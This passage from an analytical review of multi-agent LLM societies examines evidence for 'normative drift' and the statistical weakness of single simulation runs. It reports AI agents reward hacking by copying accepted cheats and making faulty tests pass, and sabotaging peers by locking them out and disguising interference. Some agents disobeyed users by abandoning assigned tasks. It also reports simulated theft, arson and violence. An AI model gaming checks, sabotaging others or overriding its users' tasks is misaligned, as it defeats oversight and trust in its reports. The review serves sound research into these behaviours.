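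The researchers also exchanged memories between agents. When an agent received another's memory, its answers on personality tests moved about 60 percent of the way towards the other agent's, slightly further than when it received the other's personal background. All these exchanges involved the same strongly authoritarian agent, so a less extreme one might have had less influence. Still, the exchanges show that accumulated memory can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, which the 15-day runs of Emergence World could only suggest.

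The pairing result may be specific to this set-up. The researchers could not establish it with other models or other sets of personal backgrounds. It was also undetectable with five worlds, the number that TerraLingua and The Energy Society each ran per version. The researchers have not released the software that runs the world.

The table compares these societies with Emergence World. Their run lengths are in different units, and according to their published accounts, only the AI Village and Emergence World ran for more than a week of real time.

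| Society | Horizon | Population | Models | Runs | Human involvement | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence World, first season | About 15 days of real time | 10 | Four, separately and mixed | One published run for each of five worlds | None reported during the runs | Identical towns end very differently |
| TerraLingua | Up to 3,000 steps, at most 100 per agent | 20 at the start | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 (eight versions, five runs each) | None reported during the runs | Lasting texts let agents build on earlier work |
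| The Energy Society | 30 rounds | 5 | Five small models, one agent each | 60 (six settings, two goals, five seeds) | None reported during the runs | A shared goal leads agents to donate at their own expense |
| AI Village | Weekdays since April 2025 | 4 at first, more than 15 by June 2026 | Leading models from several companies | One continuous run | Open chat at first, then goals, steering and approval of outreach | Newer agents persist longer, but false beliefs spread through the group |
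| Prior Computers' world | 65 hours common to all runs | 50 | Qwen3.5-122B in the main runs | 10 in the main set-up | None reported during the runs | Wide contact narrows to a few lasting pairs, some of which recur |

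## Do agents behave worse among badly behaved agents?

Akkil and colleagues use their idea of *normative drift* to warn about safety testing. If an agent's respect for rules depends partly on the agents around it, then an agent that behaves well when tested alone may not behave well among others. Their evidence comes from the mixed world of Emergence World. In their announcement, they make the stronger claim that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

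An agent might break a rule because another agent has just harmed it, because it has seen a trick work for another agent, or because it has come to treat rule-breaking as normal. All of these are peer influence, but only the last is a change in norms. An agent that retaliates may go back to obeying the rules once others stop provoking it.

### The rates in the mixed world

The main evidence is a comparison of violations per action. The published rates for the single-model worlds seem to count the LLM judge's flags, so the last column of this table shows estimated rates for completed crimes alone.

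| Model | Mixed world | Single-model world, as published | Single-model world, completed crimes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.4% | 4.6% | about 2% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 5.3% | about 3.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.5% | 0.4% | about 0.03% |
| Claude | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |

In the published figures, Grok and Gemini agents behaved better in the mixed world, and the other two behaved slightly worse. When only completed crimes are counted, the Gemini agents also behaved slightly worse there. That difference is too small to trust in either direction, especially as the mixed-world counts include at least one threat, which the crime counts exclude. The GPT-5-mini figures are based on only two crimes in one world and five violations in the other.

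The drop for Grok is much larger. The three Grok agents in the mixed world committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. At the Grok world's rate they would have committed about 105, or about 46 by the lower estimate. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but neighbours were not the only difference between the two groups of Grok agents.

Grok's rate is an average over three characters in the mixed world and all ten in the Grok world, and some of the ten roles invite conflict. Each model ran a fixed set of characters in the mixed world. Grok ran the scientist Genome, the architect Anvil and the intelligence specialist Blackbox, while Gemini ran Anchor, Flora and Mira. In the Grok world, where Grok also ran Anchor and Flora, those two were fighting within hours. A fairer comparison would use Grok's rates for the same character in both worlds, such as Blackbox or Anvil. Akkil and colleagues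 report a Grok-world rate only for Kade, 3.6 percent, and Claude ran Kade in the mixed world.

A few agents also committed most of the violations, which the averages don't show. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 violations. Anchor, which ran on the same model in the same town, committed three, and Flora's rate per action was 13 times Anchor's. Blackbox committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents.

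Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop in Grok violations to the "low-violation majority" around those agents. Elsewhere in the paper, they praise the two Claude agents in the same town for doing constructive work among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits the number of agents better, because eight residents broke few rules and two broke many. But if this mixed world can count as either a good or a bad influence, normative drift can explain a rise in violations as easily as a fall.

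Neighbours could also lower the Grok rate simply by hitting back less often. On the first day in the Grok world, Anchor answered Blackbox's punch within a minute. In a town with only three Grok agents, a punch is less likely to land on someone who hits back, so fewer fights may start. This would be a real effect of mixing models, even if no agent changed its norms.

In an interview with Shaastra, Akkil described a more direct influence, in which an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and crime spreads in the same way. The paper does not analyze this, although the time-stamped logs would make it possible. An analysis would have to account for shared circumstances, since two agents that turn violent in the same hour may both have lost their homes to the same fire.

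### Kade's three violations

The paper's example of drift in a single agent is Kade, which ran on Claude in both worlds. In the Claude world, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, Flora burned three buildings on day 4 and kept setting fires. By day 10, Flora had burned Kade's home and had burned the library twice. That day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice, Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

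Kade took more than twice as many actions in the mixed world, so it also had more than twice as many chances to break a rule. Suppose its tendency to do so was the same in both worlds, at three violations per 4,122 actions. The expected number in the Claude world is then

$$1826 \times \frac{3}{4122} \approx 1.33$$

and the probability of seeing none at all is

$$\left(1 - \frac{3}{4122}\right)^{1826} \approx e^{-1.33} \approx 0.26$$

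Kade would therefore have had a clean record in the Claude world about one time in four even if its behaviour had not changed.

This calculation assumes that every action carries the same small risk, independently of the others. Kade's violations do not look independent, since all three happened in one quarrel with one agent. If they count as a single incident, the expected number of incidents in the Claude world is 0.44, and the probability of seeing none rises to 64 percent.

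Including the other Claude agents makes the case for drift look stronger. The ten agents in the Claude world took some 20,000 actions without a violation, while Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents in the mixed world, committed three violations in 8,168 actions. If three independent violations were equally likely to occur anywhere among these actions, the chance of all three occurring in the mixed world would be only about 2 percent. For a single event, the chance would be 29 percent. The strength of this evidence therefore depends heavily on whether Kade's quarrel counts as three events or one, and one seems more accurate.

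Kade's behavior also looks more like retaliation than the adoption of a new norm. Kade stole only from Flora and committed no further violations in the remaining days. Lovely lived through the same fires and committed no violations in more than 4,000 actions. Even so, Akkil and colleagues write in the announcement that "Claude-based agents", in the plural, adopted intimidation and theft. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude world, so its peaceful record cannot show how Kade would have responded to arson there.

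### Cheating that spreads

Peer influence is easier to establish in short experiments, because researchers can repeat them and decide what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on programming tasks, each with its design, sample size and main analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played.

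Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models that did not know the experimental condition checked the flagged cases.

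In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected. In the first experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated when their record included an accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent when it held only honest work. This comparison may overstate the record's effect, because copies of the same model may cheat on the same problems whatever the record contains.

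Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied one feature at a time. Going from no accepted cheat to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments. For gpt-4.1 it rose from 9 to 86 percent, and for gpt-5.6-terra from 17 to 58 percent. Across ten comparisons, an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 72 to 197. (The odds are the chance that an agent cheats divided by the chance that it does not.)

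The marks in the record also had a large effect. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer graded the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Even with no teammates and no bad example, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

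Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission to cheat, but also that a cheat in the record shows them how. No honest solution could pass the faulty test, so a working cheat was useful information. In the first experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat without naming its source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. Some of the apparent social influence may therefore come from agents learning a technique. This would matter less in Emergence World, where every agent already has a tool for stealing.

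Honest agents could also influence their teammates. When the record showed one cheat without marking it as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12 agents, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. On a second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, so the details of a task can evidently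 affect whether bad behaviour spreads.

### Which models give in

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold for other Claude models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained two small models until they regularly tricked an automatic grader. They then gave code that these models had written for other tasks to 14 models without that training, as reference material. When the code came from the more influential of the two small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 52 to 85 percent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, and GPT-5.5 cheated in less than 1 percent.

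Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Kade, cheated in 2 to 4 percent of submissions in the same test. When it could retry a failed attempt after seeing the grader's feedback, it cheated in roughly 13 to 19 percent of cases. It also cheated on 10 to 14 percent of problems when a cheating model wrote the plan it had to carry out, and on none when the planner did not cheat. Drift in Kade is therefore plausible, though these results concern tricking a grader rather than robbing a neighbour.

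Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating will spread along a chain of agents in which each one sees $k$ submissions that passed the grader in the previous step. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among passing submissions at step $t$. If cheats are rare, the chance that an agent sees one is about $k x_t$. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that the agent then cheats successfully, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes when it has seen no cheats. Only passing submissions move on to the next agent, so the new share of cheats is about $k x_t \theta_1$ divided by $u_0$:

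$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Cheating spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five submissions and has a 10 percent chance of copying a single cheat. If it solves 80 percent of tasks honestly, $R$ is 0.63 and the cheating dies out. If the tasks are harder and it solves only 30 percent honestly, $R$ is 1.67 and the cheating spreads, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat.

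This happened in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, where cheating increased after its original source had left, and the code comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. By the same reasoning, theft might spread most easily in a town where agents rarely earn credits honestly, but the formula describes copied code, and nobody has tested it on a simulated society.

### Seeing others punished or cooperating

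Agents also respond to what happens to rule-breakers. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. They ran each version of the request 25 times. With a small fine and little chance of an audit, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier in 8 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 12 percent. After a message that a peer company had paid a fine, Grok chose one in 92 percent of cases and Gemini in 80 percent.

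News that a peer had escaped an audit had a weaker effect. It clearly reduced compliance in only two of the 12 models, including Grok, whose compliance fell by 28 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash also ran agents in Emergence World, where the tool catalogue lists no automatic penalty for crime. Emergence World might have turned out quite differently with the same agents if they had seen thieves being fined.

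Agents can also behave better among well-behaved agents. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a game in which each agent could keep its tokens or put some into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each token contributed increased the group's total but returned only 0.32 tokens to the contributor. The researchers ran each set-up five times for 20 rounds and counted any contribution as cooperation.

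Five agents running on Qwen Plus never contributed when they could not talk, and cooperated 62 percent of the time when they could. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents and all could talk, cooperation was 99.5 percent. Grok also contributed little on its own. In groups that included both Qwen and Grok, these two agents drifted towards giving nothing unless a manager could punish them.

This does not show that the cooperative agents became worse. Groups with a Qwen agent cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less without a manager, but some of those groups also contained Grok. In these groups, Qwen and Grok made up 40 percent of the five members and could account for the whole drop, even if the other three agents didn't change.

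### Copies of one model in conflict

Akkil and colleagues contrast Kade's behaviour among other models with the peaceful town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 can behave badly among its own copies. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three copies of one model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know at first that the others existed or that their tasks conflicted. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each one for four hours.

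Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work. They locked each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own interference. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce, but most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent won by force or did not end within the four hours.

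Some truces required agents to disobey their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the software ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

The study did not include a version in which the three tasks were compatible, so it does not measure how much the conflict between them contributed. It does show that agents can turn on each other without a criminal neighbour or another company's model. Sonnet 4.6 agents also escalated here when others destroyed their work, which fits the reading of Kade's case as a quarrel.

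Anthropic also found that copies of one model often make nearly identical choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents asked to write stories on any subject repeatedly chose the same title, even in separate runs. In a repeated game where each player could cooperate or betray the others, all the agents switched to betrayal at the same moment.

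This makes peer influence hard to recognise in a single-model world. If ten Grok agents become violent on the same day, they may have provoked one another, or they may have responded alike to the same prompt because they are copies of one model. Agents running on different models respond less uniformly, so a mixed world could behave differently from a single-model one even if no agent adopts its neighbours' norms.

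### Whether the influence lasts

The repeated experiments show that seeing what other agents do, and what happens to those agents as a result, can lead an agent to break more rules or fewer. The effect is very large in some models and close to zero in others. But the experiments mostly measured decisions made soon after an agent saw these things, whereas the claim from the 15-day worlds is that influence builds up over days and changes how an agent behaves in general.

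Two of Vaid's experiments come closer to testing this. In one, agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Seventy percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. In the other, a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the gap narrowed to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

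The experiment with notes is the better guide to a long simulation, because a resident of Emergence World keeps its older experiences mainly as summaries and stored memories. The experiment suggests that bad influence may fade unless the agent writes it down or its neighbours keep behaving badly. In Hu and colleagues' chains, persuasive comments preserved the influence after the agent that first cheated had left. Whether bad influence fades or persists over two weeks probably depends on what agents choose to record, but none of these experiments ran long enough to find out.

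None of them tested violence or theft among agents that live together, either. A direct test would be to run the Claude town several times with one planted arsonist and several times without. Crimes against the arsonist could be retaliation, so crimes among the other residents would be better evidence of a change in norms, especially after the arsonist has gone.

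## Why does a single run show so little?

A test with a planted arsonist needs repeated runs because ten agents living together for two weeks provide only one observation of how such a town turns out. The *unit of analysis* is what counts as one independent observation. For a claim about societies, such as "towns of Grok agents collapse", that unit is the run.

### Ten agents, one observation

The agents in the Claude town took about 20,000 actions, but these actions depend on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent actions would. A theft on the first day changes the victim's balance, its memory of the thief and what the neighbours talk about, and all of this goes into later prompts. Copies of one model also tend to make nearly identical choices, so ten of them may react to a crisis much as one would.

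Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if two actions from the same run are no more alike than two actions from different runs, and 1 if all actions in a run are the same. As evidence of how this kind of town usually behaves, $n$ actions from one run are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent actions. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the 20,000 actions are worth about 100. A longer run would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. For an outcome that the whole town shares, such as extinction, $\rho$ is 1 and the run counts once, however long it lasts. A single run also can't reveal the size of $\rho$, since estimating it requires a comparison between runs.

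Adding agents to one world has the same limit. Vaid's largest experiment on the spread of cheating had 3,072 agents at a time, but it provided only 12 observations for a claim about networks.

A single run can show that something is possible. The published Claude run shows that ten agents on that model can live together for 15 days without a crime. It also supports claims about that particular town, but it provides much less evidence about what such towns usually do or why this one stayed peaceful.

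### The arithmetic of a few runs

Suppose that a researcher runs one town and it collapses. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent exact interval, which leaves out a collapse probability only if a result at least this extreme would have a chance below 2.5 percent. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ collapses in $n$ runs is $p^n$, so the lower end of the interval is

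$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

If a simulated town collapses in its only run, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of collapse is 2.5 to 100 percent. The town may have been certain to collapse, or it may collapse in only one run out of forty. Ten collapses in ten runs narrow the interval to between 69 and 100 percent.

A comparison between two models needs a significance test as well as an interval. Suppose three runs with one model all collapse and three with another all survive. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs collapse, and two of them produce a perfect split. If the model made no difference, a perfect split would occur by chance one time in ten (p = 0.10). With four runs per model, two of the 70 possible ways produce a perfect split, so p falls to 0.03, below the conventional limit of 0.05.

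| Runs per condition | Collapse probabilities that fit if every run collapses | p-value if one condition always collapses and the other never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16–100% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 29–100% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 40–100% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 48–100% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 69–100% | 0.00001 |

The published results of Emergence World belong in the first row. Its five worlds form ten pairs, and testing all ten makes false alarms more likely. A common correction divides the limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. Even perfectly separated worlds would need six runs each, or 30 in all, to meet that limit.

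These figures are for the clearest possible results, and real results are usually messier. Counts, such as the number of crimes, carry more information than a yes-or-no outcome, but they also need repeated runs, because a single run can't show how much the count varies between runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for an average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three runs, 0.7 with ten, and 0.4 with thirty.

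A single run still provides some evidence. Someone who initially considered every collapse probability equally likely would, after seeing one run collapse, raise their estimate of the chance that the next run will too from one in two to two in three. That justifies further investigation but only weakly supports a ranking of models.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Sociologists faced this problem long before language models. A hit song looks obviously better than its rivals once it has succeeded, yet experts are bad at predicting hits. If listeners copy one another, a few early choices may decide which song wins. This is called *path dependence*, where the outcome depends on early events, so identical starting points can lead to different ends. The idea is hard to test because history happens only once.

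In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by creating several histories. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads.

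For each song, the researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between its market shares in different worlds. If $m_{i,j}$ is the share of song $i$ in world $j$, and there are $W$ worlds, then

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{W(W-1)/2}$$

With a single world, there are no pairs to compare, so the denominator is zero and unpredictability is undefined.

A song's success varied more between worlds when people could see one another's choices, and it varied still more in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues also point out that strong social influence makes people within one world seem to agree more, so success looks predictable in retrospect. A reader of Emergence World's logs could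 be misled in the same way. The Grok town's path from the first punch to extinction looks inevitable, but if the town had made peace on the second day, that would have looked inevitable too.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity rankings that people saw, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. This is stronger evidence of path dependence than a difference between worlds, because the researchers changed the early history themselves and later choices followed.

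Agents in a simulated town influence one another in many more ways than listeners who see a download count do, which should make separate runs diverge more. But ten copies of one model resemble each other more than ten teenagers do, which could make the runs more alike. The only way to find out which effect is larger is to run the simulation repeatedly.

### The lake that sometimes survives

GovSim, a simulation of shared resources, is simple enough for researchers to repeat. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. All five run on the same model. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If less than five tons are left, the lake collapses. A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 months.

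The researchers ran each setting five times. With GPT-4o, the lake survived in all five runs. In two other versions with the same mathematics, GPT-4o succeeded in one run of five when the agents shared a pasture and two of five when they shared a river. The effect of such changes in wording is a separate problem from chance. Someone who had run the river version only once would have reported either a success or a failure, and could not have known that both were common.

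Even five runs show little, since two successes in five are consistent with any true success rate between 5 and 85 percent. The lake had five successes and the river had two, but this difference has a p-value of 0.17, so chance could easily explain it.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to a group of four agents that had spent three months together. Across the three versions, successes fell from eight of 15 runs to five, which again could easily be chance (p = 0.46). But the score for how equally the agents shared the resource fell from 94 to 72 out of 100, a drop much larger than the margin of error of about three points in the original runs. With few runs, a graded measure may reveal an effect that a count of successes can't.

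A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of the study. Their *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) ran the fishing version with eight of the original models, three times each. Each model had the same outcome as before, either sustaining the fish stock or failing to.

They also mixed two models, DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini, in the same lake:

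| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Months survived in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, 4, 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 |

One run would have been enough to describe most of these groups, but it would have been badly misleading for the group with three strong agents and two weak ones, which was close to the boundary between survival and collapse. The mixed world of Emergence World, which ended with three survivors, may also be close to that boundary. If so, its figures are the most likely to change in a repeat run.

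The rules of the lake also show how an early event can decide the outcome of a run. The agents choose their first catch before they have spoken. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues published, a GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month while each of the others took ten. If two of the five agents did this, the group would catch 70 of the lake's 100 tons, and the remaining 30 would double to 60. A full lake can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month, or ten per agent, but a lake of 60 tons can sustain only 30, or six per agent. If the agents then agreed on ten tons each, which would have preserved a full lake, they would ruin the depleted one, leaving ten tons and starting the third month with 20.

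### When repeats agree too well

The original study and its reproduction differ on one result. Both added a warning to the prompt that the fish population would shrink if everyone caught more than a certain amount. With this warning, the small model Llama-3-8B kept the fish population from collapsing in one of five runs in the original study and in all three runs in the reproduction. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the two results may not conflict.

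The results for the same model without the extra sentence are harder to explain. In the original study, all five runs collapsed after one month, and their scores for equality and overuse were identical to two decimal places. In the reproduction, all three runs lasted two months. Piatti and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely answer every time, so their five runs may have been close to copies of one run. A difference in hardware or software could then change all the runs in the same way.

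Repeated runs measure only the kinds of variation that the experimenter allows. Five nearly identical runs show that a result is stable on one machine with one version of the program. To show that the result holds more broadly, researchers need runs that differ in the ways another laboratory's runs would.

### Thirty months of a simulated forum

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) ran 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. Each run covered 30 days and used a different random seed. They compared the runs with 30 separate months of the real forum. Each figure below is an average for 30 days, with the standard deviation in brackets.

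| Measure | Simulated forum | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 593 (32) | 569 (146) |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) |
| Average toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.143 (0.016) | 0.119 (0.020) |

A single simulated month with 904 comments would have looked realistic, because many real months had more. But the 30 runs show that the simulation produces too many comments on average. Its 99 percent interval is 880 to 927, while the real forum's is 601 to 865. The numbers of opening posts and users roughly match. Tomašević and colleagues caution that even 30 runs would miss smaller differences.

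The repeated runs also show that the simulated months vary too little, which an average would not reveal. The number of opening posts varied by about 5 percent between simulated months and by about 26 percent between real ones. Some of this gap is expected, because the real months come from different periods in the forum's life, while the simulated months all have the same settings. Still, a researcher who used the simulation to judge how unusual a busy month is would be far too confident.

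The small spread may not be typical of agent societies. The forum's agents have no memory of their own and see at most three earlier items in a thread, and the program replaces inactive users every day. An early quarrel therefore has little chance to shape the rest of the month. The agents in Emergence World, by contrast, carry diaries, debts and grudges from one week to the next.

### What a "representative run" is worth

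Akkil and colleagues describe each published run as representative of several runs whose broad behaviour was consistent. In their account of the experiment, they do not say how many runs they did or how they chose which to publish, and they promise to release logs only for the published runs.

By the arithmetic above, if "several" means three Grok towns and all of them died out, the true probability of extinction could be as low as 29 percent. If it means ten, the lower limit is 69 percent. It also matters what they counted as consistent. Every Grok town may have been extinct within a week, or some may have had a few survivors and merely been more violent than the Claude towns.

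The choice of runs could also have changed the results. Reporting the first run of each world would introduce no bias. Reporting the run closest to the middle would give typical figures but hide the spread. Reporting the run that best illustrates a world's character would exaggerate the differences between worlds, even if the choice were made honestly. If the level of violence in five runs follows a normal distribution, the most violent run is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the most violent Grok run and the calmest run of another model would therefore widen the gap by more than two standard deviations on average.

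There is no sign that the company picked the most striking run of each world. The five published runs took place over the same dates, so it may have picked them as one batch, which would have left much less room for selection.

The statement has some value even without the details. Akkil and colleagues had seen the other runs, and it would be surprising if they had called the results consistent after watching a Grok town thrive. This makes the broadest findings, such as the early end of the Grok town, more credible than if there had been only one run. It doesn't support the more detailed findings, because Akkil and colleagues also say that specific numbers varied. For example, nobody outside the company can tell whether Kade broke any rule in the other mixed runs.

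The company could settle most of this by publishing a short table with one row per run, listing the start date, the number of survivors, the crimes and the date of the last death. It could do so without releasing any more logs.

### Why researchers run so few

The most obvious obstacle to repeating runs is cost. Piatti and colleagues estimated in April 2024 that one 12-month run of GovSim cost $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4, and they spent about $1,500 in total on such models. Curvo and colleagues, who paid the fees themselves, left out the Claude models because of the expense and cut the number of runs from five to three.

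Repeating an experiment can be difficult even with enough money. When Curvo and colleagues first tried GovSim's public code, its setup files did not work, and they had to update the software. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers, because, as Piatti and colleagues explain, some randomness remains in how computers run the model, and researchers cannot control a vendor's servers. Vendors also withdraw models, and a simulated town that reads live news will get different news each time it runs.

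Some of these problems have technical solutions. Tomašević and colleagues ran an open model on their own computers, with fixed random seeds and a stored list of 1,000 links for the agents to share. Anyone can run that model again in ten years, whereas the Grok 4.1 Fast of spring 2026 will exist only as long as its vendor keeps it. But their results concern a small open model, not the commercial ones that companies use.

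Taillandier and colleagues treat stability across random seeds as a minimum requirement even for exploratory work, which only aims to suggest hypotheses. By that standard, a study that reports one run has not yet produced a hypothesis worth testing. That seems too strict for exploratory work, since a chance result can still suggest a good question, but it is reasonable for anything a paper presents as a finding.

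### Getting more from the same money

The simplest remedy is to do many shorter runs. The Grok town lasted about four days, so a researcher who wants to know whether Grok towns usually collapse could run many of them for a week each. But short runs miss anything that develops slowly. The confirmed lies in the Claude town began on the tenth date in the records, so one-week runs would have missed them.

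A second method is to restart many copies from a saved state. In principle, a researcher can copy the town's database at any moment and run each copy separately. To test how much an early event mattered, a researcher could go back to the minute before Blackbox first punched Anchor in the Grok town, then run ten unchanged copies and ten in which the program blocks that punch. If both groups are equally violent by midnight, the punch made little difference. Copies from later days would show when the outcome became fixed. Akkil and colleagues place that point within the first week, based on a single run of each world.

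Ten runs continued from the same saved state share a past, so they are not independent. They can show what tends to follow from that state, but not how often other simulated towns would reach a similar one. To estimate that, a researcher needs several runs started separately.

Researchers can also decide in advance how many runs to make, what will count as a collapse and which comparison matters most. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop after a striking result or adjust a definition until the towns fit it. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), a study of how personality affects political division among agents, every model first had to pass a questionnaire check, set in advance, that its agents showed their assigned personalities. The study covers 991 runs, each with a society of 100 agents. Bin Tareaf reports the measures that failed the checks as well as those that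 passed, and withdraws three of four apparent links between political division and the accuracy of a group's answers because they did not hold up under closer analysis.

The easiest remedy is to release the results of every run, including the dull ones and those that crashed. Bin Tareaf has released data for each run. The music experiments set the precedent, and Salganik's *musiclab* directs readers to anonymised data from all of them.

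### A budget of $7,500

These choices all draw on the same budget. In a hypothetical example, a 15-day run of a town with ten agents takes 20,000 model calls, roughly the number of actions in the Claude town. Each call sends 10,000 tokens and returns 500, at prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million returned, with no discounts. A call then costs 3.75 cents, a full run costs $750, and each simulated day costs $50, so a budget of $7,500 pays for 150 days.

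| Plan | Runs per condition | Best possible p-value for one pair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditions for 15 days | 2 | 0.33 | Cannot separate any two conditions from chance |
| Two conditions for 15 days | 5 | 0.008 | Leaves out three conditions |
| Five conditions for 5 days | 6 | 0.002 | Misses everything after the fifth day |

The first plan is the most like the published study and the worst of the three for comparing models. The third plan can compare all five worlds, even after correcting for ten tests, but it might end before a town like GPT-5-mini's died out.

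Saved states allow a compromise. The researcher runs two conditions four times each for six days, which uses 48 of the 150 days and can give a p-value of 0.03 if the early outcomes separate perfectly. The researcher then picks one saved town at random from each condition and continues each town five times for nine more days, which uses another 90. The first stage tests whether the two kinds of town differ early on, and the second shows how much a town's later course can still vary. The remaining 12 days, worth $600, are a reserve for runs that crash.

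The complexity of the simulated world affects the budget even more than the plan does. A GovSim run uses about 680,000 input tokens, compared with 200 million for the town in this example. At the same assumed prices, a GovSim run would cost about $4, so the $7,500 would pay for about 1,900 of them. A laboratory could afford to test an idea about cooperation hundreds of times on GovSim's simulated lake before trying it in a few towns.

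## Does the outcome come from the model or from the world built around it?

More runs reduce the influence of chance, but every repeat of a town uses the same prompts, roles and tools. If their wording pushes agents towards violence, it does so in every run. Call everything except the model the design. The number of crimes in run $r$ of a town with model $m$ and design $d$ then has three parts:

$$Y_{m,d,r} = \mu_m + b_{m,d} + \varepsilon_r$$

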